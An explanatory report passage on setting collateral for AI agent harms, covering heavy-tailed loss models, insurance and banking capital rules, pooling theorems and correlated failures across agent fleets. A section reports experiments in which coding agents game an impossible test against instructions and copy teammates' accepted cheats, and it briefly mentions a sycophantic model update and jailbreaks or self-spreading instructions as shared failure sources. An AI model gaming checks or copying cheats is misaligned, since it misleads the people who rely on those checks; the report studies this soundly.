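Small errors in α matter most where the tail is heaviest. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.4 raises the 99.9 percent VaR by 39 percent, from $100 million to $139 million. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 multiplies the VaR by more than five, from $19 billion to $100 billion. Some published estimates of α for cyber losses fall between 0.6 and 0.7, so uncertainty in α alone could put a stake set at this VaR anywhere in that range.

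The statistical uncertainty in a single estimate can be just as large. For malicious cyber incidents in the Advisen database, Eling and colleagues give an estimate of 0.90, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.17. If each loss had a minimum of $1 million, the 99.5 percent VaR would be $360 million at the central estimate, $93 million at the top of the interval and $4.5 billion at the bottom. A deployer would naturally favour one of the two lower figures and a potential victim the highest, and the data alone can't settle the disagreement.

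A higher confidence level doesn't solve the problem either. At α = 0.7, raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the stake 27 times larger, yet one loss in 1,000 still exceeds the stake. Half of those losses exceed $52 billion, or 2.7 times the stake.

All these figures are for one loss, while most regulations refer to the total over a year. A deployer with ten independent losses a year at α = 0.7 would need about $52 billion for the 99.5 percent level, 27 times the figure for a single loss, because the largest loss dominates the total and there are ten chances of a very large one.

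### The price of a layer

A policy limit keeps an insurer's average cost finite. So does covering only a layer of a loss, which is the part between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. For a loss X, the party covering the layer pays nothing if X is below a, X − a if X is between a and b, and b − a if X is above b.

To find the average cost, imagine cutting the layer into slices one dollar thick. The insurer pays for the slice at height x only if the loss exceeds x, so the slice costs P(X > x) dollars on average. Adding up all the slices gives

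average cost of the layer = ∫ P(X > x) dx, from a to b

No slice can cost more than a dollar on average, so the layer can't cost more than b − a. This holds for every α and every other distribution. For the Pareto loss, the integral is

θ^α × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) / (1 − α), or θ × ln(b/a) when α = 1

The price of the layer from zero to $1 billion is the average loss when each loss is capped at $1 billion, which was $24 million at α = 0.7. A stake is also a bottom layer, since its owner pays for harm only up to the amount posted.

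With a minimum loss of $1 million, the average cost per loss of each layer is as follows.

| Layer | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $10 million | $3.3 million | $2.3 million | $1.4 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | $6.6 million | $2.3 million | $0.43 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $13.2 million | $2.3 million | $0.14 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $26.4 million | $2.3 million | $0.043 million |
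| $10 billion to $100 billion | $52.6 million | $2.3 million | $0.014 million |

At α = 1.5, the upper layers add almost nothing to the cost, so a policy with a very high limit costs little more than one with a low limit. At α = 0.7, each layer costs twice as much as the one below it because it covers far more dollars, even though each dollar of cover costs less. The layer from $100 million to $1 billion costs about 1.5 cents per dollar of limit, and the layer from $10 billion to $100 billion costs about 0.06 cents.

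A layer's price is also less sensitive than VaR to errors in α. When α falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the cost of the $100 million to $1 billion layer rises about 80 percent, from $13 million to $24 million, while the 99.9 percent VaR rises more than fivefold.

Limits also make the premium principles usable again. For the $100 million to $1 billion layer at α = 0.7, the proportional hazards principle with ρ = 1.3 gives a premium of $34 million, and the standard deviation principle with λ = 0.25 gives $37 million. The exponential principle also gives a finite premium, but if the insurer keeps the risk aversion it used for refunds, that premium is unreasonably high, only about $4,800 below the layer's $900 million limit. The risk-aversion parameter has to suit the size of the insurer and the layer.

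These are theoretical prices. Investors in catastrophe bonds, who can lose no more than their principal, generally want considerably more than the average cost. But a bounded layer at least has a finite average cost to start from, which is a good reason for insurers to insist on limits. Losses above the top layer still have an infinite average cost when α is 1 or less, and the limit only means that the insurer doesn't pay them.

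### Rules that set capital by probability

Regulators already use probability to set how much capital companies must hold. Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, sets the requirement at the 99.5 percent VaR over one year, a 1-in-200-year standard (Article 101, in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor). The requirement covers existing business and the new business expected over the next 12 months.

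If the years are independent, an insurer holding exactly this amount has an 18 percent chance that its losses will exceed it in at least one of the next 40 years. The rule also covers only quantifiable risks, and it excludes strategic decisions and damage to reputation from operational risk. An AI catastrophe whose probability nobody can agree on could easily be left out of the calculation.

Swiss insurance rules come closer to accounting for heavy tails. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cites a standard document for the Swiss Solvency Test, which gives most major damage losses a default α between 1 and 2. The default for some aircraft insurance is exactly 1, which makes the mean infinite unless the model also caps the loss.

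For banks, the equivalent standard is 99.9 percent. The Basel Committee, a group of national supervisors that writes international banking standards, applies it to credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Committee says banks should cover the average loss through pricing and provisions, and hold capital for the gap between the average and the 99.9 percent VaR. It judged that holding capital against the loss of an entire loan portfolio in one year would be economically inefficient because such a loss is so unlikely.

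Leaving out an adjustment for loans longer than a year, the capital per dollar lent is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD]

PD is the average chance of default, LGD is the share of the loan lost in a default, and R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. For a loan with a 1 percent chance of default, a 45 percent loss if it defaults, and R = 0.2, the formula gives a default rate of 14.6 percent in a 1-in-1,000 bad year. The bank then needs capital of about 6.1 percent of the loan.

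This formula would work badly for AI agents. It assumes normal distributions throughout, and it is designed for loans, where the bank can't lose more than it lent. An agent can cause harm many times larger than the value of the contract it was working on.

The stated level can also overstate the actual protection. *99.9%*, a study of the Basel II rule, found that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be able to absorb losses. It estimated that an average bank's loss-absorbing capital would cover unexpected losses with a probability of 95 to 99 percent, so such a bank could fail as often as once in 20 years. Collateral could also protect less than its stated level if a deployer posted assets that lost their value in the disaster they were supposed to cover.

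Basel uses other methods for other risks. For losses on traded assets, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes a rule based on ES at 97.5 percent. For normally distributed losses, this is almost the same as the 99 percent VaR. For the Pareto loss at α = 1.5, the ES is $35 million and the VaR is $21.5 million, and for α of 1 or less the ES is infinite. For operational losses such as fraud and failed systems, where some estimates of α fall below 1, the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* starts from an indicator taken from the bank's financial statements. This avoids the infinite mean, but a bank's accounts are only a rough guide to how badly its systems could fail.

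### The maximum probable loss of a rocket launch

The US rules for commercial space launches are closer to the problem of AI agents, because they deal with rare accidents that injure outsiders. Congress created the arrangement in 1988, partly because two treaties already made the US government liable for damage that US space launches caused abroad (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, 2025).

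Before each launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a "maximum probable loss", and the operator must insure that amount or show that it can pay in some other way. *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (14 CFR part 440, eCFR text of August 2026) defines it as the largest loss reasonably expected from the launch. For most third parties, a loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property and personnel involved in the launch, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

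These probabilities are per launch, so they aren't directly comparable with the annual levels for insurers and banks. If every requirement sat exactly at its threshold, an operator with 100 launches a year would face roughly a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a third-party loss above the insured amount, which is still far lower than 1 in 200.

The actual requirement can be much lower, because the regulation caps it. Third-party claims divide into layers as follows.

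| Layer of third-party claims | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Up to the maximum probable loss, but no more than $500 million or what the world insurance market offers at reasonable cost | The operator's insurer, or the operator |
| The next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars | The US government, if Congress provides the money |
| Anything above that | No money set aside |

Insurance for government property has a separate cap of $100 million, again subject to what is available at reasonable cost. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the inflation-adjusted government layer at $3.1 billion in 2017. The $500 million cap is not adjusted for inflation, so the private share of the cover shrinks over time.

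The government layer is less certain than the insurance below it. The FAA must prepare a compensation plan, the President must submit it, and Congress must approve it. The layer excludes harm caused by the wilful misconduct of the operator or other participant asking the government to pay. It also excludes launches under experimental-type permits and covers only licences whose complete applications arrive by 30 September 2028, according to the current statute in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. But the government may pay from the first dollar if a standard exclusion in the operator's policy rules out the harm and nobody will insure it at a reasonable price.

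Some details would suit collateral for AI agents well. The insurance must pay from the first dollar, and an operator can have a deductible only if it puts that amount in escrow or shows that it has the money free and available. The insurer must pay even if the operator goes bankrupt or stops paying its premiums. Victims therefore don't depend on the operator's solvency for payment from the bottom layer of coverage.

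The 1-in-10-million threshold would be much harder to copy. A rocket carries a known amount of fuel over a planned route, so physical limits cap the damage from even a very unlikely accident, and the FAA can calculate it. A Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million has no upper limit. At α = 1.5, the loss with a 1-in-10-million chance of being exceeded is $46 billion. At α = 0.7, it is $10,000 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world.

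A launch-style rule for AI agents would therefore depend mostly on its cap. With α = 0.7, one loss in 77 would exceed $500 million, and about one in 310 would exceed the insurance and a $3.1 billion government layer combined. The requirement could also fall well below $500 million, because it can't exceed what insurers will sell at a reasonable cost. If they offered only $50 million of cover for a new kind of agent, the deployer would need only that much, and about one loss in 15 would be larger.

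## Why pooling independent heavy-tailed risks can backfire

Deployers can share a fund instead of each posting a full stake, and for ordinary risks this saves a lot of money. Suppose 100 deployers each run a purchasing agent that places 100 orders a year, with the same 1 percent failure rate and $50 cost per failure as before. Separately, each needs a stake of $200. Together they place 10,000 orders, and a fund of $6,500, or $65 each, gives the same margin of three standard deviations.

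The saving comes from the law of large numbers. The average of many independent losses settles near the mean, so each member's share of the pool is close to $50 in most years. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2026) gives a more general argument by comparing a share of the pool with the whole of one loss picked at random from the group. Sharing replaces the random loss with the group's average, which leaves the mean unchanged and removes some of the variation. A risk-averse member therefore prefers the pool, provided the mean is finite.

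With an infinite mean, as Chen and Wang note, the average never settles, so adding members pushes each one's share up.

### The theorem

Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved a stronger result, which holds for pools of any size. Take independent Pareto losses X₁ to Xₙ with the same minimum and the same tail index α of 1 or less. Let a member bear a fraction w₁ of the first loss, w₂ of the second and so on, with the fractions adding up to 1 and at least two of them above zero. Then, for every amount x above the minimum loss,

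P(w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

This is first-order stochastic dominance, which means one loss is at least as likely as another to exceed any given threshold. Whatever stake a member posts, its share of the pooled losses is more likely than its own loss to exceed that stake.

The proof is short for two members who split their losses equally, with α = 1 and a minimum loss of $1 million. Alone, a member has a 10 percent chance of losing more than $10 million. In the pool, its share reaches $10 million whenever either loss reaches $19 million, because the other loss is at least $1 million. Each loss has a 1-in-19 chance of reaching $19 million, and the chance that at least one does is 10.2 percent. Including other cases, such as two losses of $15 million, raises the chance to 11.5 percent. The same argument works at every threshold and, by adding one member at a time, for larger pools. It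 also extends to α below 1, because such a loss is an α = 1 loss raised to a power above 1, which increases the largest losses the most.

This cannot happen when the mean is finite, unless the losses always equal one another. A pooled share that exceeded every threshold more often than a single loss would have a higher mean, but pooling identically distributed losses leaves the mean unchanged.

Côté and Wang object to describing the result as "diversification increases risk". In their view, pooling brings each member's loss closer to the mean, as it always does, and the loss gets larger here because the mean is infinite. This is a fair objection to the wording, but a member with a finite stake still has to worry about the size of its loss.

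### How fast the pool imports extremes

Pooling divides a member's own loss by n, but it also exposes the member to everyone else's losses. A rough calculation shows which effect wins:

1. With a heavy tail, a very large total nearly always comes from one very large loss. A member's equal share therefore exceeds x roughly when some single loss exceeds nx.
2. Under a power law, a loss above nx is n^α times rarer than a loss above x.
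3. Any of the n members could suffer that loss, so there are n chances of it.

Putting these together gives

P(share > x) ≈ n × P(X > nx) = n^(1−α) × P(X > x)

When α is below 1, adding members to the pool increases the number of chances of a large loss faster than it reduces the probability that each loss is large enough to push a member's share over a high threshold. The table shows the probability that a member's share exceeds the threshold, divided by the probability that the member's own loss would.

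| α | Pool of 10 | Pool of 100 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Suppose every member suffers one loss of at least $1 million. At α = 0.7, pooling 100 members raises each member's 99.5 percent VaR from $1.9 billion to about $14 billion. At α = 1.5, pooling lowers it from $34 million to about $10 million.

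The approximation holds only for thresholds far above the average loss. Vincent shows that pooling always raises the chance of exceeding a low enough threshold, even for well-behaved losses. At α = 1.5, for instance, a single loss exceeds $2 million 35 percent of the time, but a share in a pool of 100 usually does, because the average loss is $3 million. When the mean is infinite, pooling raises the chance of exceeding every threshold.

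Estimates of α for cyber losses cluster around 1, so pooling these risks could be mildly harmful or fairly useful. A pool of 100 makes a very large loss 1.6 times as likely if α is 0.90, one of the estimates by Eling and colleagues, but reduces the likelihood by two thirds if α is 1.24, the value Dacorogna and colleagues prefer. A deployer therefore can't count on a cyber pool to save as much as a pool for refunds would.

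Pooling can still backfire when most deployers have no catastrophe in a typical year. If each of 100 members has an independent 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, a member alone would pay in about one year out of 100, while a member of the pool would pay something in about 63. Chen, Embrechts and Wang show that the dominance still holds when catastrophes don't happen every year, whether they have separate triggers or the same one, as long as their sizes are independent of one another and of the triggers.

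### Capping each loss

A cap makes the mean finite, so the theorem can't hold at every threshold, but *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves that it still holds at lower ones. If n members share losses equally and each loss is capped at c, pooling is still worse for every threshold from the minimum loss up to c/n. One loss at the cap alone brings every member's share to c/n, so the cap doesn't affect whether the share exceeds a threshold below that level.

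The height of the cap therefore matters a great deal. The table gives approximate 99 percent VaRs for α = 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1 million.

| Cap on each loss | Alone | Share in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $720 million | $55 million |
| $100 billion | $720 million | $1.1 billion |
| No cap | $720 million | $5.2 billion |

With a $1 billion cap, the theorem covers thresholds only up to $10 million, and pooling reduces the required stake by more than 90 percent. With a $100 billion cap, the theorem covers thresholds up to $1 billion, and pooling increases the required stake.

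*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* tests pooling on real records of 1,274 marine insurance losses, with an estimated α of 0.92, and 10,915 bills for fighting wildfires in Alberta, with an estimated α of 0.85. The marine losses were rescaled so that the two sets had a similar average size. When the two were treated as independent, the VaR of the total was higher than the sum of the separate VaRs at levels up to about 98.5 percent. Above that the order reversed, and regulators usually set capital at 99 percent or above. But the records contain few losses that large, and any real record has a largest loss, so the reversal may only reflect where the data stop.

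### The nondiversification trap

When losses are capped, a large pool can also work even where a small one makes things worse. Suppose each insurer has covered one loss, up to a policy limit of $1 billion, and has $100 million to pay it. Losses again have α = 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million. The table gives the chance that an insurer's equal share of the pooled losses exceeds its $100 million.

| Insurers in the pool | Chance of running out of money |
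|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 1.6% |
| 100 | Below 0.001% |

In a pool of up to ten insurers, a single $1 billion loss brings each member's share to at least $100 million, so each new member mostly adds another risk that could make them all fail. With 20 insurers, it takes about two such losses to bring each share to $100 million. All 20 would be safer together than alone, but two or five of them would be right to refuse to start a pool, because one that small would make each of them more likely to fail.

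Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, call this kind of outcome a nondiversification trap. In their model, insurers may decline to offer catastrophe cover or to join a reinsurance market (where insurers insure one another), even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability. Ibragimov and colleagues think a central agency could have a role in coordinating the insurers. In the example above, an agency could get 20 insurers to commit at the same time without putting in any money.

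### Members with limited liability

Limited liability keeps a company's own expected loss finite, but it doesn't make pooling attractive in the way a cap on each loss can. Such a cap applies before the pool adds up the losses, while limited liability applies afterwards, to the member's share. If that share is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold, limited liability doesn't change this for thresholds below the member's assets.

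Suppose 100 members have $10 million each, and each causes one uncapped loss with α = 0.7 and a minimum of $1 million. Alone, a member loses everything 20 percent of the time and pays $4.3 million on average. In an equal pool, each member's share of the losses exceeds $10 million about 90 percent of the time, and each pays nearly $10 million on average.

Victims collect nearly $1 billion in total with the pool, compared with about $430 million if the members stand alone, because the pool uses everyone's assets to pay for the few enormous losses. A regulator that mainly wants victims compensated might therefore require a pool that every member would rather leave. But most of the members would then be bankrupt at the same time.

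The members wouldn't form a pool voluntarily. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* analyses a market where each participant starts with one infinite-mean Pareto loss and can trade parts of it for a premium. In any stable outcome, participants may swap whole losses, but nobody holds a mixture. When the mean is finite and participants measure risk by expected shortfall, there is a stable outcome where everyone shares every loss proportionally.

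The result changes with outside investors who start with no such loss and tolerate the risk better than the original holders, because both sides can then gain from a transfer. Each investor does best to take a slice of a single loss instead of a mixture. As more investors join, the price falls and each slice gets smaller, which spreads one loss over more capital without exposing anyone to additional losses.

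### Extensions to other distributions

Real losses never follow a Pareto distribution exactly, so it matters whether the theorem holds for other distributions. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a broad class of infinite-mean distributions, including the Fréchet distribution, which describes the largest of many heavy-tailed losses. Within this class, sharing losses more equally is always worse, and so is enlarging a pool that shares them equally.

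The paper also covers a standard insurance model, where claims arrive at random and each has a random size. In this model, more equal sharing is worse at every threshold if and only if the claim sizes belong to the paper's class of distributions. This is useful for sizing collateral because a deployer usually has to cover a year's claims, not a single loss.

Vincent drops the assumption that all members face the same distribution. He compares pooling with bearing the whole loss of one member, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the pool's weights. He gives conditions under which pooling is worse at every threshold. These conditions can hold for some weights and fail for others. When losses come in whole units, for example, equal sharing is worse at every threshold, but some unequal splits are not.

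In *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, Liu and Mao (2026) study losses that accumulate over time. Under their conditions, spreading a fixed exposure over several independent sources of loss raises the chance of ruin within any given period. They also show that two losses can have the same tail even though the theorem holds for only one of them, because dominance at every threshold also depends on the smaller losses. This matters less for a stake set far out in the tail, since the n^(1−α) approximation depends only on the tail.

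### Which pools the result fits

The theorem best describes a mutual agreement in which members share all losses, with no limit on claims, and the losses have an infinite mean. A few AI developers would come close to this case if they promised to cover one another's catastrophes in full, their losses were independent, and α was below 1. A pool for improper refunds would not come close, nor would a large pool with a low limit on each claim.

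Existing disaster pools mostly avoid the problem by design. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang, 2025) studies pools that cover only a layer of each member's loss, as the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility does for governments in its region. Such pools usually combine distant regions or different kinds of disaster to keep the losses close to independent. The paper measures a member's gain by adding the member's premium to the VaR of the losses the member keeps, then dividing the sum by the member's VaR without the pool. A ratio below 1 means the pool helps.

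The layer the pool covers has to start below the member's own VaR. Otherwise the member needs the same stake as before and also pays a premium. A deployer with a 99 percent VaR of $720 million would gain nothing, by this measure, from a pool that paid only for losses above $1 billion.

A pool for catastrophic losses from advanced AI could also have trouble finding enough members. If only five developers joined, each with $100 million and a $1 billion limit on claims, the trap example would apply to them, and each would be safer alone. Lowering the limit to $200 million would fix this, because only several large losses at once could exhaust the members' funds, but the pool would leave most of a $1 billion loss uncovered.

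## Failures that strike many AI agents at once

The pools in the last section had members with independent losses, but losses from AI agents may not be independent. Two deployers in different industries can run the same model on the same cloud service, and a fault in the model or the service could lead to claims against both in the same week. Claims that arrive together can exhaust a pool even when each loss is modest and the average loss is finite.

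### Where shared failures come from

Insurers call the build-up of losses from one cause accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues sort its sources for AI agents into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Many deployers depend on one component | A cloud service, a popular application or payment tool, a foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath an agent) |
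| Correlation | Separate deployments suffer from the same outside trigger | A court ruling that widens liability, a "jailbreak" that defeats the safeguards of every model, a flaw in a protocol that nearly all agents use |
| Systemic risk | Harm arises from agents interacting | Feedback loops like those in stock market flash crashes, collusion, malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent |

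A fault at one company could already affect many AI agents at once. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud services that agents run on, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for about 80 percent of the market. A deliberate change to a model can also introduce a fault. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

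Some features of the market make failures less correlated. Each provider maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Frequent updates also limit how long a flaw can go undiscovered in old software. Trout and colleagues add that security researchers, not attackers, found most of the known vulnerabilities.

Backups help most when a model goes offline. They help much less when it stays online but makes bad decisions, because nobody has a reason to switch until the damage shows. Frequent updates remove old flaws, but each one can also expose every customer to a new flaw on the same day.

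### A common shock among 1,000 deployers

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their failures are independent, they average 10 failures a year, with a standard deviation of about 3. There are 21 or fewer failures in 99.9 percent of years, so a shared fund of $21 million covers all losses in those years.

Now suppose that half of each deployer's 1 percent chance of failure comes from a common shock, such as a faulty model update. In one year out of 200, the shock costs every deployer $1 million. In other years, each deployer has about a 0.5 percent chance of failing on its own. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the fund now has to hold $1 billion, because the standard allows it to fall short in only one year out of 1,000 and the shock happens more often than that.

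| | All failures independent | Half the probability from a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in a typical year | $10 million | $5 million |
| Fund for 99% of years | $18 million | $12 million |
| Fund for 99.9% of years | $21 million | $1 billion |

Without pooling, each deployer would need a $1 million stake to meet the 99.9 percent standard, or $1 billion in total. Pooling cuts that total by 98 percent if failures are independent, but saves nothing if the shock is possible. If the deployers kept only the $21 million fund and the shock occurred, victims would recover about 2 percent of their losses.

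A lower standard can be misleading. At 99 percent, the fund is smaller with the common shock than without it, because the standard excludes a shock this rare and ordinary years have fewer failures. The 1-in-200-year standard for European insurers would also exclude a shock with a probability of 0.4 percent.

Past claims would give little warning. Ten years of records have a 95 percent chance of containing no shock, and the average loss calculated from such records would be about $5 million a year, half the true figure.

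### Nagaraj and Lee's result for large fleets

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a general version of this example. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, and the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They write the loss from agent k as

L_k = a_k × M × B + ξ_k

B equals 1 if the common shock occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and a_k, which averages 1 across a large fleet, is how strongly the shock affects agent k. The last term, ξ_k, is agent k's own loss. The proof assumes that the ξ_k are independent of one another and of the shock, and that they all have the same distribution, with mean μ and finite variance.

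As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall (ES) of the average loss per agent, at confidence level τ, approaches

M × p/(1 − τ) + μ, provided p is no larger than 1 − τ

The agents' own losses average out to μ, but the shock does not because it affects the whole fleet at once. The worst 1 − τ of cases include every case with a shock, so a fraction p/(1 − τ) of them have one.

For the 1,000 deployers, M is $1 million, p is 0.5 percent and μ is about $5,000. The 99 percent ES is about $505,000 per agent, 50 times the average loss of $10,000. Without the shock, but with the same average loss, ES per agent would fall towards $10,000 as the fleet grew. At levels above 99.5 percent the proviso fails because every outcome in the tail includes a shock, and ES is M + μ, or $1,005,000.

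The assumption of finite variance excludes any power law with a tail index of 2 or less, which rules out most published tail estimates for cyber losses. The theorem also takes p and M as given, so it proves that a shared shock sets a floor under the risk but not that the floor is high. A regulator would have to estimate p and M before using the formula to set a stake. Nagaraj and Lee warn that all their numerical parameters are illustrative, and they call calibration to real data the central open problem.

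They also extend the model to agents that respond to one another by adding λ times the other agents' average loss to each agent's loss. The floor then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), so it doubles when λ is 0.5. A constant λ only amplifies an existing shock. But if agents defer to one another more under stress, λ rises for all of them at once, which acts as a common shock even when every agent runs on a different AI model.

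Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether deference rises under stress. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models played a trading game originally run with finance professionals. The models followed the crowd against their own information in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the humans. This is reassuring about ordinary conditions, but models instructed to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

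### Cheating that spreads between agents

There is better evidence that one agent's misconduct can change what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system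 had accepted it.

Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which gave these results.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Catching a cheat was therefore not enough to stop others from copying it. However, adding one line to the record to note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent.

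Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

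Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating passes between agents, including from small open models to stronger commercial ones. But the ranking of models may not hold across studies. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that paper's tests.

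These experiments come close to showing cause and effect, because Vaid changed one feature of the record at a time. Their main limits are that every task was a programming problem with an impossible test and that Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The experiments also measure rule-breaking, not financial loss. Even so, they are a good reason not to base a stake on tests of an agent working alone. The same model with the same instructions went from cheating in 7 percent of cases to nearly all of them, and the extra cheats came in clusters.

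Whether a problem dies out or spreads through a fleet depends on the branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a large random network, an outbreak stays small if this ratio, β, is 1 or less. If β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of the whole fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

The ratios for different routes of spread add together. Suppose software exploits alone give a ratio of 0.8, which is safe. If agents can also persuade one another to take the harmful action, and this adds 0.4, the total rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach about 31 percent of the fleet. Dividing the network into sealed segments blocks the exploits but not the persuasion, unless it also limits which agents can message one another.

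Warnings seem to work against persuasion if they arrive early. In experiments by Vaid's team, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted the cheat. *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied goals and ideas that agents pass on to one another, similarly found that these did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

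### How often different models make the same mistake

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if their models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

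The agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an underlying architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even those from different companies, so it may grow as models improve.

More recent studies have tested groups of models instead of pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information:

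effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one item on average.

Shared mistakes affect stakes that depend on the chance of detection, such as AgentCity's. Its minimum stake assumes three independent checkers, and would have to be larger if they shared mistakes as often as the judges in Kohli's study did.

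Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. On 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, every model was wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1 percent. Like the Basel formula for loan losses, that statistical model assumes a single shared, normally distributed factor. A regulator who adapted the Basel formula to AI agents could therefore underestimate the chance that all of them fail at once, even with the pairwise correlation measured correctly. The 5.2 percent figure is based on only 17 problems, and the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

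These studies show that different model names are weak evidence that agents will fail independently. They can't provide the probability of a common shock, because they measure wrong answers on tests rather than financial losses, and real deployers don't all give their agents the same question on the same day.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Gorelick (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million.

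Insurance covered only a small part of the loss. Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, expected cyber policies to pay 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion, because many companies had low policy limits and large deductibles. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion and noted that policies typically start to cover an outage only after 4 to 12 hours. The highest estimate it listed from another firm was $3 billion, still small next to the tens of billions that Trout and colleagues give for the total US loss.

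For insurers, the event was therefore manageable. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, put the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3 to 10 percent of a year's cyber premiums worldwide. It thought this might be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, but far below the extreme scenarios that modellers consider. The limits and waiting periods protected the insurers, and their customers bore most of the cost. United Airlines' insurer argued in court that it owed nothing because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

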